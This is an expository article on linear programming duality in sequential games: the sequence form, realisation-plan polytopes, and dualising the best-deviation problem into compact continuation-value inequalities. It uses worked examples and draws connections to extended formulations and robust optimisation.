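# Linear programming duality and the constraint that no deviation is profitable in sequential games

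## Sequential games, plans of play and linear programs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' actions as well as their own. In a sequential game, such as poker or a negotiation in several rounds, the players act one after another, often without seeing everything that has happened before. A basic question about any such game is whether a proposed way of playing it is stable, meaning that no player can earn more on average by switching to another plan while the others follow the proposal. Game theorists call such a switch a deviation. The best-known stability condition of this kind is the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies of the others.

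Testing for stability means comparing the prescribed behaviour with the best possible deviation, but a sequential game usually has far too many deviations to list. Linear programming is the theory of maximising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Its duality theorem can replace the maximum over all deviations with a small system of inequalities, provided there is a compact way to write down a player's plans.

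### The game tree

The extensive form describes a finite sequential game as a tree. Play starts at the root and ends at a leaf, which specifies a payoff for every player. Every other node is either a decision point, where one player picks a branch, or a chance move, such as shuffling a deck, whose outcome follows known probabilities.

Players do not always know where in the tree they are. An information set is a group of decision points that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. A poker player holding a king cannot see whether the opponent has a queen or an ace, so both situations belong to one information set. All decision points in an information set must offer the same moves, since otherwise the player could tell them apart by the moves available.

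A small game from *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 2002) illustrates everything that follows. Player 1 first chooses L or R. The move R ends the game and gives player 1 a payoff of 3. After L, player 2 chooses l or r, and then player 1, who has not seen that choice, picks S or T. Player 1 receives 0 after l and S, 2 after l and T, 6 after r and S, and 5 after r and T. Player 1 therefore has two information sets, one containing only the root and the other containing the two nodes after l and r.

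A pure strategy fixes one move at every information set of a player, including those the player may never reach. Player 1 has four pure strategies: (L,S), (L,T), (R,S) and (R,T). The last two differ only in player 1's move at an information set that can't be reached after R, so they lead to the same result whatever player 2 does. They are therefore equivalent, and one can merge them.

A player with k separate two-way decisions has 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ᵏ pure strategies, which is more than one billion when k is 30. *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, a set of lecture slides by von Stengel, shows the simplest tree of this type. Player 2 opens with one of k moves, and player 1 sees the move and gives one of two answers to it. Each further opening move adds three nodes to the tree and doubles the number of player 1's strategies. In the mathematician Harold Kuhn's simplified poker game, a player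 has 13 information sets and 8,192 pure strategies.

Merging equivalent strategies does not reduce their number much. In the tree with k opening moves, it does not reduce the number at all, because player 2's move determines which decision player 1 will face, and no move of player 1 rules out any of those decisions. The slides also contain a less extreme family of trees, in which the number of strategies left after merging still grows exponentially in the square root of the number of nodes.

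### Sequences in place of strategies

A pure strategy holds more information than any single play of the game can use. The probability of reaching a given leaf depends on player 1's strategy only through the probability that player 1 makes the moves on the path to it. A sequence is the list of one player's own moves on the way to a point in the game tree. Player 1 in the example has five sequences: the empty sequence ∅, L, R, LS and LT.

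Every sequence except the empty one ends with a particular move at a particular information set, so a player has one sequence for each move, plus the empty one. A player therefore never has more sequences than the tree has nodes. This doesn't reduce the count in the small game, where five sequences replace four pure strategies, but for the poker player with 13 two-way decisions, 27 sequences replace 8,192 pure strategies.

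The count relies on perfect recall, the assumption that players never forget their own earlier moves or observations. Under this assumption, exactly one sequence of a player's own moves leads to each of that player's information sets. If player 1 could reach the choice between S and T after either L or R, and could not remember which, they would have to choose S with the same probability in both cases. This condition equates two ratios of sequence probabilities, so it is not linear.

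The difficulty would remain under any notation. Koller and Megiddo (1992) studied two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They proved that deciding whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. They also gave an efficient algorithm for players with perfect recall. Everything below assumes perfect recall.

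Players may also randomise. A realisation plan is a vector y that gives, for each sequence, the probability that the player's strategy assigns to making all the moves in it. Suppose player 1 chooses L with probability 0.6 and, if the second decision comes up, S with probability 0.75. Then y_L = 0.6 and y_R = 0.4, while y_LS = 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and y_LT = 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The empty sequence always has probability 1.

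These numbers obey a simple rule. At each information set, the probabilities of the sequences that end there must add up to the probability of the sequence leading there. One can picture probability as water that enters at the root and divides at every decision without any loss, which is why researchers speak of flow equations. For player 1 they are

- y_∅ = 1
- y_L + y_R = y_∅
- y_LS + y_LT = y_L

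With everything moved to one side, the equations take the form Fy = f, where F is a matrix with one column per sequence, and one row per information set in addition to the starting row:

| Row of F | ∅ | L | R | LS | LT | Entry of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Choice of L or R | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choice of S or T | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The equations and the condition y ≥ 0 (no probability is negative) together describe player 1's plans completely. Any vector that satisfies them comes from a way of playing, which can be recovered by division. The probability of S at the second decision is y_LS / y_L, here 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. If y_L is zero, player 1 never plays L and so never reaches that decision, and any probabilities will do there.

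Romanovskii found this description, the sequence form, in 1962. Selten (1988) and Koller and Megiddo (1992) arrived at it independently. In *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, von Stengel (1996) developed it into a general substitute for the table of pure strategies.

### The polytope of plans

A polytope is a bounded region defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities, like a polygon but in any number of dimensions. Its vertices are its corners, the points that do not lie strictly between two other points of the region. The set Y = {y ≥ 0, Fy = f} is a polytope because the flow equations keep every coordinate between 0 and 1. Its vertices are exactly the player's pure strategies, with equivalent ones merged.

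A pure strategy makes every move with probability 0 or 1, so its realisation plan consists of zeros and ones. Since every coordinate of a realisation plan is between 0 and 1, a plan of zeros and ones cannot lie strictly between two different plans, and so it is a vertex of the set of realisation plans.

For the other half, take any plan y in Y and recover its local probabilities by division. Now let the player draw a move for every information set before the game begins, independently and with those probabilities, and then stick to the result. This is a lottery over pure strategies, and it plays each sequence with the same probability as y does. Every plan is therefore a weighted average of pure ones, and a plan that is not itself pure cannot be a corner. The plan from the example splits up as

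(1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.45, 0.15) = 0.4 × (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) + 0.45 × (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) + 0.15 × (1, 1, 0, 0, 1).

The three vectors on the right stand for "R", "L then S" and "L then T". There are no other vertices, because (R,S) and (R,T) both correspond to the first vector.

A few constraints can define a polytope with many vertices. If a player has 13 two-way decisions and none rules out another, Y has 8,192 vertices, but 14 equations and 27 sign conditions define it. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some vertex, so the best randomised plan against fixed opponents is worth no more than the best pure strategy. Searching all of Y for a best deviation therefore gives the same answer as searching only the pure strategies.

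### Why expected payoff is linear

The probability of arriving at a leaf is a product of three numbers: the probability of the chance moves on the path, the probability that player 2 plays their sequence, and the probability that player 1 plays theirs. Let x be player 2's realisation plan. Multiplying each leaf's probability by its payoff and adding up gives player 1's expected payoff,

3x_∅y_R + 0x_ly_LS + 2x_ly_LT + 6x_ry_LS + 5x_ry_LT,

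or xᵀAy for short. The matrix A has a row for each sequence of player 2 and a column for each sequence of player 1. An entry holds the payoff at the leaf where the two sequences meet, multiplied by the probability of any chance moves on the way, and it is zero if the pair leads to no leaf. Where several leaves share a pair of sequences, because chance separates them, their contributions add up.

When player 2's behaviour is fixed, player 1's expected payoff is a linear function of y. If player 2 plays l and r with probability one half each, the payoff is 3y_R + 3y_LS + 3.5y_LT. The plan from the example then earns 1.2 + 1.35 + 0.525 = 3.075, and "L then T" earns 3.5, the most player 1 can get against this behaviour.

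If we used the local probabilities directly, p for L and s for S, the payoff would be 3(1 − p) + 3ps + 3.5p(1 − s), which contains the product ps. Longer games have more such products, and the payoff is not convex as a function of a player's local probabilities, a drawback that Farina (2023) lists for this representation in *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games*. The sequence form gives each product its own variable. With more than two players, the payoff has one factor per player at each leaf. *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games* (2023) points out that the payoff is then multilinear, meaning that it is linear in each player's plan when the other players' plans are fixed.

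### Linear programs and their duals

Finding the best plan against fixed opponents is now a linear program, that is, the problem of maximising a linear function over a region that linear constraints define. Every linear program has a partner, its dual, and an example with two variables shows where the partner comes from:

maximise 3y₁ + 5y₂ subject to y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 8, 3y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 12, y₁ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 0.

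The point (0, 4) satisfies the constraints and gives 3y₁ + 5y₂ = 20. We can find an upper bound on 3y₁ + 5y₂ without trying other points. Multiplying the first constraint by three gives 3y₁ + 6y₂ ≤ 24, and because y₂ is not negative, 3y₁ + 5y₂ is also at most 24.

Other multipliers may give a lower ceiling. Multiply the first constraint by v₁ ≥ 0 and the second by v₂ ≥ 0, and add them. The result bounds the objective from above provided that the combined coefficient of y₁ is at least 3 and that of y₂ at least 5. Looking for the lowest ceiling of this type is again a linear program, the dual:

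minimise 8v₁ + 12v₂ subject to v₁ + 3v₂ ≥ 3, 2v₁ + 2v₂ ≥ 5, v₁ ≥ 0, v₂ ≥ 0.

The multipliers v = (2.25, 0.25) satisfy both conditions and give 18 + 3 = 21. The point y = (2, 3) satisfies the original constraints and gives 6 + 15 = 21, so 21 is the maximum. A reader can check both vectors by hand without knowing how they were found.

For plans of play the constraints are equations, and the pair looks like this:

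- Primal: maximise cᵀy subject to Fy = f, y ≥ 0.
- Dual: minimise fᵀv subject to Fᵀv ≥ c.

The dual has one variable for each primal constraint and one constraint for each primal variable. A dual variable for an equation may have either sign, but one for a "≤" constraint, as in the numerical example, must be nonnegative.

Weak duality is the statement that every feasible v (one that satisfies the dual constraints) bounds every feasible y: cᵀy ≤ fᵀv. The proof takes one line,

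cᵀy ≤ (Fᵀv)ᵀy = vᵀ(Fy) = vᵀf.

The inequality holds because Fᵀv is at least c in each coordinate and y is not negative. The last step uses Fy = f. In the example, 20 ≤ 24 is an instance of weak duality.

By strong duality, if the primal and the dual both have feasible solutions, then some feasible y and some feasible v give the same value, so the dual's lowest upper bound equals the primal's maximum. In the example above, both values are 21. Strong duality is harder to prove than weak duality, and von Stengel refers readers to linear programming textbooks for the proof.

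### Projection and size

Extra variables can reduce the number of linear inequalities needed to describe a region. For example, consider the set of vectors y with n coordinates for which |y₁| + … + |yₙ| ≤ 1. Describing this set with y alone takes 2ⁿ linear inequalities, one for every choice of plus and minus signs. If we add a variable tᵢ for each coordinate, we need only the 2n + 1 inequalities tᵢ ≥ yᵢ, tᵢ ≥ −yᵢ and t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ 1. For n = 20, this reduces the number of inequalities from 1,048,576 to 41.

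The longer vectors (y, t) form a region in a larger space. The original region is its projection onto the y-coordinates, which is the set of all y for which some t satisfies the constraints. An extended formulation is a description of a polytope that uses extra variables and far fewer inequalities.

A description of a game has polynomial size if the number of its variables and constraints, and the number of digits in its coefficients, stay below some fixed power of the size of the game tree, written out node by node. A list of pure strategies does not have polynomial size, but the flow equations do, because their number grows only linearly with the tree. For a full-scale card game the tree can itself be enormous, so a description of polynomial size can still be very large.

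In *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Ganzfried (2026) combines the flow equations with an extended formulation. An extensive-form proper equilibrium requires worse mistakes to be much rarer than milder ones. To enforce this, Ganzfried restricts the probabilities at each information set to a polytope whose corners are all the orderings of one fixed list of numbers. With ten moves there are 3,628,800 orderings. Ganzfried avoids listing them by adding a ten-by-ten grid of auxiliary variables, in which each row and each column must sum to the probability of the sequence leading to that information set. Projecting the grid away leaves exactly the realisation plans that satisfy the restriction.

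## Replacing the maximum over deviations by its dual

Suppose a designer is choosing a strategy x from a polytope X, the outer set, and one of the players could abandon the prescribed behaviour for some other plan y in Y = {y ≥ 0, Fy = f}. By deviating, that player expects to earn xᵀAy. Complying earns them bᵀx, where b is a list of known coefficients. No deviation is profitable if

max over y in Y of xᵀAy ≤ bᵀx.

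This incentive constraint is easy to check for a given x, because the left-hand side is then a linear program. It is harder to handle when x is unknown, for example when the designer wants the highest-revenue strategy that satisfies the constraint. As a function of x, the left-hand side is the maximum of many linear functions, one for each pure plan of the deviating player. There are usually far too many plans to write out an inequality for each. Duality gives an equivalent system with one inequality per sequence and one more for the limit bᵀx.

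### From a maximum to a system of inequalities

Hold x fixed for the moment. Then Aᵀx is a vector of constants, one for each of the deviator's sequences, and the left-hand side of the incentive constraint is the linear program

maximise (Aᵀx)ᵀy subject to Fy = f, y ≥ 0.

Its dual is

minimise fᵀv subject to Fᵀv ≥ Aᵀx.

The vector v has one entry for each row of F, that is, one for each of the deviator's information sets and one for the start of the game. The two programs have the same value, so the incentive constraint holds exactly when the minimum of fᵀv is at most bᵀx.

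A maximum stays below a limit only if every candidate does. For a minimum, one candidate is enough. The minimisation can therefore disappear, and what remains is a question of existence: x satisfies the incentive constraint if and only if some v satisfies

- Fᵀv ≥ Aᵀx
- fᵀv ≤ bᵀx.

Now x can vary again. Both x and v have only constant coefficients in the two lines, so the system is linear in x and v together. A designer can add a linear objective and the constraints that define X, then solve the whole problem with an ordinary linear programming solver. Von Stengel observes the same for zero-sum games, where the dual constraints stay linear even if the opponent's strategy becomes a variable.

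The original program does not allow this. If y became an unknown alongside x, the product xᵀAy would no longer be linear. Worse, the solver could satisfy the constraint by choosing a harmless deviation. The constraint would then require only that some deviation earn no more than bᵀx, which is almost always true and proves nothing about the others.

Weak duality makes the new system sound, meaning that it never accepts a strategy with a profitable deviation. Suppose x and v satisfy both lines, and take any deviation plan y. Then

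xᵀAy ≤ (Fᵀv)ᵀy = vᵀ(Fy) = vᵀf ≤ bᵀx.

The steps up to vᵀf follow from weak duality, and the last step uses the upper bound on fᵀv. The argument holds even if v is not optimal, so anyone given x and v can check by arithmetic alone that no deviation is profitable.

Strong duality makes the system complete, so every robust strategy satisfies it. If no deviation is profitable, the maximum is at most bᵀx, and strong duality gives a v with fᵀv equal to that maximum. Completeness requires Y to describe the deviator's options exactly, as it does under perfect recall.

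### Continuation values

The matrix F has a simple structure, and so does the system Fᵀv ≥ Aᵀx. In the small game of the previous section, let v₀ belong to the start, v₁ to player 1's choice between L and R, and v₂ to the later choice between S and T. The five sequences give five inequalities:

- ∅: v₀ ≥ v₁
- L: v₁ ≥ v₂
- R: v₁ ≥ 3
- LS: v₂ ≥ 6x_r
- LT: v₂ ≥ 2x_l + 5x_r

If player 2 plays l and r each with probability one half, the last two lines require v₂ to be at least 3 and at least 3.5. The smallest possible values are v₂ = v₁ = v₀ = 3.5, and 3.5 is the most that player 1 can earn against this behaviour.

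The general pattern is the same. Take any sequence σ that ends with a move at information set I. Its column in F has a 1 in the row of I and a −1 in the row of every information set that can come next after σ. The corresponding inequality is therefore

v_I ≥ (Aᵀx)_σ + the sum of v_J over all information sets J that can come next.

The term (Aᵀx)_σ is the immediate payoff of the move, which comes from the leaves the player can reach after σ without moving again. The value at an information set is at least the immediate payoff of each move there plus the values of the information sets that follow it. Each entry of v is therefore an upper bound on what a deviator can still earn from that point, and is called a continuation value. Since f has a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, fᵀv equals v₀, the bound for the whole game.

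The inequality sums the values of the following information sets, although a player reaches at most one of them in any single play, because each value already includes the probability that chance and the other players lead the game there. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Games with Sequential Actions*, a chapter of their textbook on multiagent systems, describe v_I as the portion of the player's total expected payoff that comes from play after I. In an example from von Stengel's slides, the opponent's first move decides which of two choices player 1 will face. Against the opponent's fixed strategy, one choice contributes 2 whichever move player 1 picks, and the other contributes 1 or 0, so the best total is 2 + 1 = 3.

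Weighting by probability also keeps the system linear. An expected payoff conditional on reaching I, by contrast, would require dividing by the probability of reaching I, which depends on the unknown x.

Some moves, such as L in the small game, always lead to another decision by the same player. Their immediate payoff is zero, so the inequality compares only continuation values. Shoham and Leyton-Brown state that such inequalities always hold with equality at the optimum, which is true for the empty sequence but not in general. For example, if player 2 always plays l, the choice after L is worth 2 while R gives 3, so v₁ = 3 and v₂ = 2 is an optimal solution, and the inequality v₁ ≥ v₂ is strict.

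### Backward induction and the smallest solution

Backward induction finds the value of the best deviation by working backward from the end of the game. At an information set where the player has no later moves, it records the payoff of the best move. At an earlier one, it adds to each move's immediate payoff the values already recorded for the information sets that can follow, and records the highest total. In *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, Farina, Ling and colleagues (2019) find the best deviation from a mediator's recommendations with a single such pass through the game tree.

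The recorded values, written v*, satisfy every dual inequality, and v*₀ is the best deviation value. They are also the smallest solution at every information set. At the last information sets, the inequalities require v_I to be at least the payoff of each move, so v_I is at least the best payoff, which is v*_I. Further up the tree, raising the later values never lowers the bounds on the earlier ones, so v_I is at least v*_I there too. If the best deviation value is at most bᵀx, then v* solves the system, which proves completeness for sequential games without the general strong duality theorem.

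The dual system, however, also admits values larger than v*. Backward induction sets each value equal to a maximum, which is not a linear condition, so the dual only requires each value to be at least as large as each candidate. The constraint still works, because if any solution v has v₀ ≤ bᵀx, then v*₀ ≤ v₀ ≤ bᵀx, and the best deviation is within the limit. But the continuation values a solver returns may exceed what a deviator could earn at some information sets. Finding the true values requires running backward induction on the final x.

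The same device is common in the theory of Markov decision processes, which model a single agent acting repeatedly in a changing environment. The value V(s) of a state s is the maximum, over actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) replace this equation with one inequality per action and then minimise the sum of V(s) over all states, which lowers every V(s) to its true value. An incentive constraint doesn't need this objective, because it requires only that v₀ can stay under a limit.

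The system needs the constraint fᵀv ≤ bᵀx. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out, in the context of Nash equilibria, that v can otherwise grow without bound. One could then satisfy the remaining inequalities for any x by making the continuation values large enough, so the system would exclude no strategy.

### An example with signals

Consider a game in which the tested player picks a signal, A or B, and a hidden number, 1 or 2. The four combinations have probabilities x = (x_A1, x_A2, x_B1, x_B2), which add up to 1. The deviator can stay out and take 2, or enter. After entering, the deviator sees the signal and guesses the number, earning 6 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. Suppose that complying is worth 4, so the best deviation value must not exceed 4. (A constant limit also has the form bᵀx. Since the probabilities add up to 1, it is enough to set every entry of b to 4.)

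The deviator has three information sets: the choice between staying out and entering, the guess after A and the guess after B. Their continuation values are v₁, v_A and v_B. The value v₀ for the start only has to be at least v₁, so we can leave it out and apply the limit to v₁ directly. The system is

- v₁ ≥ 2 (stay out)
- v₁ ≥ v_A + v_B (enter)
- v_A ≥ 6x_A1 and v_A ≥ 6x_A2 (guess after A)
- v_B ≥ 6x_B1 and v_B ≥ 6x_B2 (guess after B)
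- v₁ ≤ 4 (the limit).

Take x = (0.35, 0.15, 0.3, 0.2). After A, guessing 1 contributes 6 × 0.35 = 2.1 and guessing 2 contributes 0.9. After B, the contributions are 1.8 and 1.2. The values v_A = 2.1, v_B = 1.8 and v₁ = 3.9 satisfy all seven inequalities, so the strategy passes. The values v_A = 2.2, v_B = 1.8 and v₁ = 4 also satisfy them, with less room to spare.

Signal A appears with probability 0.5, and the number is then 1 with probability 0.7. A deviator who has seen A therefore expects 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 from guessing 1, which is more than 4. The strategy still satisfies the constraint because a player decides whether to enter before seeing the signal, so the continuation value weights the 4.2 by 0.5, the probability of A.

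Now take x = (0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2). The inequalities force v_A up to at least 2.4 and v_B up to at least 1.8, so v₁ must be at least 4.2. That breaks the limit, and no choice of v can repair it. To find the guilty plan, one looks for the inequalities that hold with equality at the smallest v. They are the ones for entering, for guessing 1 after A and for guessing 1 after B. Adding them to the limit cancels v₁, v_A and v_B and leaves

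6x_A1 + 6x_B1 ≤ 4,

a condition on x alone, which this strategy violates because 2.4 + 1.8 = 4.2. The left-hand side is the expected payoff of entering and always guessing 1.

The best deviation can also depend on the signal. With x = (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4), both numbers are equally likely overall, so a deviator who ignores the signal earns 3. Guessing 1 after A and 2 after B earns 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, so x fails as well.

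With k signals instead of two, there are 2k + 3 inequalities, of which 2k are for the guesses. A pure plan is either to stay out or to enter with a fixed guess for each signal, so there are 2ᵏ + 1 pure plans.

| Signals | Inequalities with continuation values | Inequalities in an explicit list of plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 11 | 17 |
| 10 | 23 | 1,025 |

With two signals, the dual system is longer than the system it replaces and adds three variables. It becomes shorter starting at four signals, and the difference then grows very quickly. With ten signals, the dual system adds only 11 variables.

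### Extra variables in place of a long list

The cancellation that exposed the guilty plan works in every game. Multiply each inequality in Fᵀv ≥ Aᵀx by a nonnegative number y_σ, multiply the limit fᵀv ≤ bᵀx by a nonnegative number t, and add everything up. The variables v cancel exactly when Fy = tf. If t = 1, this is the flow equation, so the multipliers are themselves a deviation plan, and the sum is

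xᵀAy ≤ bᵀx.

Any other positive t only rescales the inequality. If t = 0, no probability enters at the root, so all of y is zero and every term of the sum is zero. Eliminating v from the system therefore gives only the incentive inequalities for the deviation plans. The inequality for a randomised plan is an average of those for pure plans, so the inequalities for pure plans suffice.

This is an instance of a general theorem that Balas (2005) starts from in *Projection, Lifting and Extended Formulation in Integer and Combinatorial Optimization*. The multipliers that cancel the unwanted variables form a cone, and the projection needs at most one inequality for each extreme ray, or edge, of that cone. For an incentive constraint, these rays correspond to the corners of Y, which are the deviator's pure plans. Balas also notes that projection does not change conditions that involve only the remaining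 variables, so x must still belong to X.

Some of the resulting inequalities may be redundant. In the signal game, the plan of staying out gives 2 ≤ 4, which is true for every x. The inequalities for the plans that enter are all necessary. With ten signals, there are 1,024 such plans, and for each one we can construct an x that only its inequality rules out. For each signal, this x assigns probability 0.07 to the number that the plan guesses and 0.03 to the other number. The plan then earns 6 × 0.7 = 4.2, which is above the limit of 4. Every other plan that enters differs in at least one guess and earns at most 6 × 0.66 = 3.96, so the designer cannot drop the chosen plan's inequality. Any linear description that uses x alone needs at least 1,024 inequalities.

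The dual system is thus an extended formulation of the set of robust strategies, much smaller than any description without extra variables could be. Conforti, Cornuéjols and Zambelli (2010), in *Extended formulations in combinatorial optimization*, call such a formulation compact if it has polynomially many added variables and inequalities. For the player in Kuhn's simplified poker, the dual system would add 14 variables and 28 inequalities in place of 8,192 inequalities.

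Savings of this kind also occur outside game theory. Kaibel (2011), in *Extended Formulations in Combinatorial Optimization*, gives the example of the polytope whose corners are the orderings of the numbers 1 to n. Describing it in its own coordinates takes 2ⁿ − 2 inequalities, or 1,022 for n = 10. With a grid of auxiliary variables, like the one in Ganzfried's work on proper equilibria, the only inequalities needed are n² sign conditions, or 100 for n = 10. Kaibel also observes that a dynamic programming algorithm, which solves a problem by combining solutions to smaller ones, often leads to an extended formulation about as large as the algorithm's running time. Backward induction is such an algorithm, and the dual system has one inequality for each move it evaluates.

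Lancia and Serafini (2016), in *Deriving compact extended formulations via LP-based separation techniques*, give a still more general way to replace a long list of constraints with a compact extended formulation. It works whenever a small linear program can solve the separation problem, which is to decide whether a point satisfies all the constraints and, if not, to find one it violates. For incentive constraints, this means finding the deviator's best plan, and the flow equations make that a small linear program.

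Rothvoß (2011) explains in *Some 0/1 polytopes need exponential size extended formulations* that a compact formulation lets a designer optimise any linear objective in polynomial time with general-purpose software. But Rothvoß also proved that some polytopes have no compact formulation, whichever extra variables one chooses. Here the dual is short because Y has a short description. The outer set X also needs a short description, and taking the dual of the deviator's problem does not provide one.

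Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2022) apply the step to three kinds of correlated equilibrium in *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games*. In their theorem, they state that the number of inequalities is polynomial and mention only the correlation plan as an unknown. The theorem has to be read as including the dual variables too, because without them the number of inequalities can be exponential, as the signal game shows.

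### Why the combined region is bounded

A feasible v can be larger than necessary, but if X is bounded, it cannot be arbitrarily large.

Every continuation value is bounded below, since it is at least the value that backward induction would compute, which is itself bounded below over a bounded set of strategies. The upper bounds follow by working through the tree starting at the root. First, v₀ is at most bᵀx. The inequality for the empty sequence then gives an upper bound on the sum of the values at the player's first information sets. Since each of these values is bounded below, each must also be bounded above. The same reasoning applies to each later group of information sets in turn.

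In the signal game, v_A and v_B are nonnegative and sum to at most v₁, which lies between 2 and 4, so neither can exceed 4. The four probabilities and three continuation values form a polytope in seven dimensions.

Because the combined region is bounded, any linear objective has a maximum at a corner of that region, as long as at least one robust strategy exists. This holds even if the objective includes continuation values, for example to penalise strategies that leave a deviator with good prospects.

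### Allowing a small gain

Sometimes a designer is willing to accept a strategy from which players could gain a little. Let ε be the largest acceptable gain. The constraint becomes

max over y in Y of xᵀAy ≤ bᵀx + ε,

and only one line of the dual system changes, to fᵀv ≤ bᵀx + ε. In the signal game, the strategy (0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2) failed because a deviator could earn 4.2 instead of 4. It passes for any ε of at least 0.2.

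Since ε enters linearly, it can also be an unknown. Minimising it gives the strategy whose best deviation is least profitable. In the signal game the minimum is −1. If both numbers are equally likely after each signal, every plan that enters earns 3, 1 less than complying. No strategy gives a smaller ε, because "always guess 1" and "always guess 2" earn a total of 6, so at least one of them earns 3 or more.

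Farina and colleagues use this version for correlated play. They write a deviator's gain as ξᵀAy − bᵀξ, where ξ is the correlation plan, and take the largest gain over both players and all their deviations. After they dualise, a single variable u bounds every gain, so minimising u finds the plan with the smallest incentive to deviate. Requiring u ≤ ε instead gives all plans in which no deviation gains more than ε.

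Papers on solving games measure the gain from deviating in closely related ways that can give different numbers. *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2018) calls a pair of strategies an ε-Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. It defines exploitability as the average of the two players' largest gains. If one player could gain 0.2 and the other nothing, the exploitability is 0.1, but the pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium only if ε is at least 0.2. Giving each player an incentive constraint with the same ε enforces the ε-Nash condition, which is stricter than requiring exploitability of at most ε.

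### The same step in robust optimisation

Nothing in the derivation depends on the deviator being a player in a game. Robust optimisation deals with decisions that must remain acceptable for every possible value of some uncertain data, such as next month's demand or the strength of a material. The set of values that the decision maker wants to guard against is the uncertainty set. A typical constraint has the form

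(a + Pζ)ᵀx ≤ d for all ζ with Dζ + q ≥ 0,

where x is the decision and ζ the uncertain data. There are infinitely many such ζ, so this is an infinite list of inequalities.

Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, remove the list in three steps. They rewrite the constraint as a limit on the maximum over ζ, replace the maximum by the minimum of its dual, and drop the minimisation because a single feasible dual vector w is enough. The result, the robust counterpart, is

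aᵀx + qᵀw ≤ d, Dᵀw = −Pᵀx, w ≥ 0.

The uncertain data correspond to the deviation plan y, the uncertainty set to Y, and w to the continuation values. The signs differ only because the constraints take different forms. In this example, ζ may be negative and must satisfy inequalities, so the dual has an equation and nonnegative variables. Deviation plans are nonnegative and satisfy equations, so their dual has inequalities and variables of either sign.

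The assumptions also match. Gorissen and colleagues require the decision maker to fix x before the data become known, just as a deviator chooses a plan against a strategy that is already fixed. They also note that replacing an uncertainty set with its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its points, does not change the constraint. Similarly, allowing the deviator to randomise makes no difference in a game.

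The simplest uncertainty set is a box, in which each of n uncertain numbers varies independently between −1 and 1. A box has 2ⁿ corners, but its robust counterpart contains only a sum of absolute values, which n extra variables can express, as in the previous section. If the uncertainty set is a ball, the counterpart contains the length of a vector and is no longer linear, but efficient algorithms can still solve it.

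Gorissen and colleagues date the first published study of robust optimisation to Soyster in 1973 and most of the field's development to after 2000. Game theorists worked on similar problems earlier. According to von Stengel's survey, Charnes studied zero-sum games over polyhedral strategy sets in 1953, and Romanovskii used them for sequential games in 1962. The method remains standard, and *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also replaces an inner maximum with its dual to derive the counterparts for three kinds of polyhedral uncertainty set. For constraints that have no convenient dual, Gorissen and colleagues recommend adding violated scenarios one at a time, which also works for deviations.

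An incentive constraint compares x with the best alternative, whereas a typical robust constraint compares it with a fixed budget. Regret minimisation is closer to an incentive constraint. The regret of a decision is the amount by which its cost exceeds that of the best alternative, once the true costs are known. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) considers yes-or-no decisions about a set of items whose costs lie in known intervals. The worst case for a decision x is that every item in x has its highest cost and every other item its lowest. This leaves an inner problem over the alternatives y, and replacing it by its dual turns the search for the smallest worst-case regret into a single minimisation. The replacement is valid only if the inner problem has the same value as its dual, which is not guaranteed when y must take whole-number values.

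## When the replacement is exact and when it fails

The derivation of the dual system relied on several properties that the deviation set Y has in sequential games with perfect recall. If Y lacks one of them, the system can reject safe strategies, accept unsafe ones or stop being linear.

### Strong duality for polytopes

Strong duality requires only that the primal and the dual both have feasible solutions. If Y is a non-empty bounded polytope, the primal is feasible and its value is bounded, so the dual is feasible too. This holds for any payoffs Aᵀx, and therefore for every x. Because the argument treats each x separately, the replacement would still be exact if the outer set X were curved or contained only whole-number points, although the designer would need a different solver.

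The replacement remains exact when Y is unbounded, but it can fail when Y is empty. If Y is unbounded and some x offers the deviator an unlimited payoff, no feasible v exists, so the system correctly excludes that x. If Y is empty, there are no deviations and every strategy is robust, but the dual may have no feasible solution. For example, no y satisfies 0·y = 1. If the payoff is y, the dual constraint is 0·v ≥ 1, which no v satisfies, so the system wrongly excludes every strategy. The flow equations alone never cause this problem because a player always has at least one plan. It can arise when a modeller adds restrictions, such as a budget that no plan can meet.

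### What forgetting does

The second condition is that Y is the convex hull of the deviator's pure plans. The flow equations guarantee this under perfect recall. Suppose instead that a player sees a fair coin toss, presses a button to continue, and then forgets the result. The player must now name the result and earns 4 for the right answer. Any answer is right with probability one half, so the best deviation value is 2.

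Two sequences, "continue after heads" and "continue after tails", lead to the same information set. The flow equations treat the answer after each sequence as a separate decision, so they allow the plan "heads after heads, tails after tails", which would earn 4 but cannot be carried out by the player. In the dual system, each answer has its own continuation value of at least 4 × ½ = 2, and v₀ must be at least the sum of these two values.

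If complying yields 3, the prescribed strategy has no profitable deviation, since no real deviation yields more than 2. The dual system still rejects it, because v₀ cannot be at least 4 and at most 3. The system remains sound, because every real plan satisfies the flow equations, so any strategy that passes has no profitable deviation. But it is no longer complete, since it can reject a strategy that has no profitable deviation.

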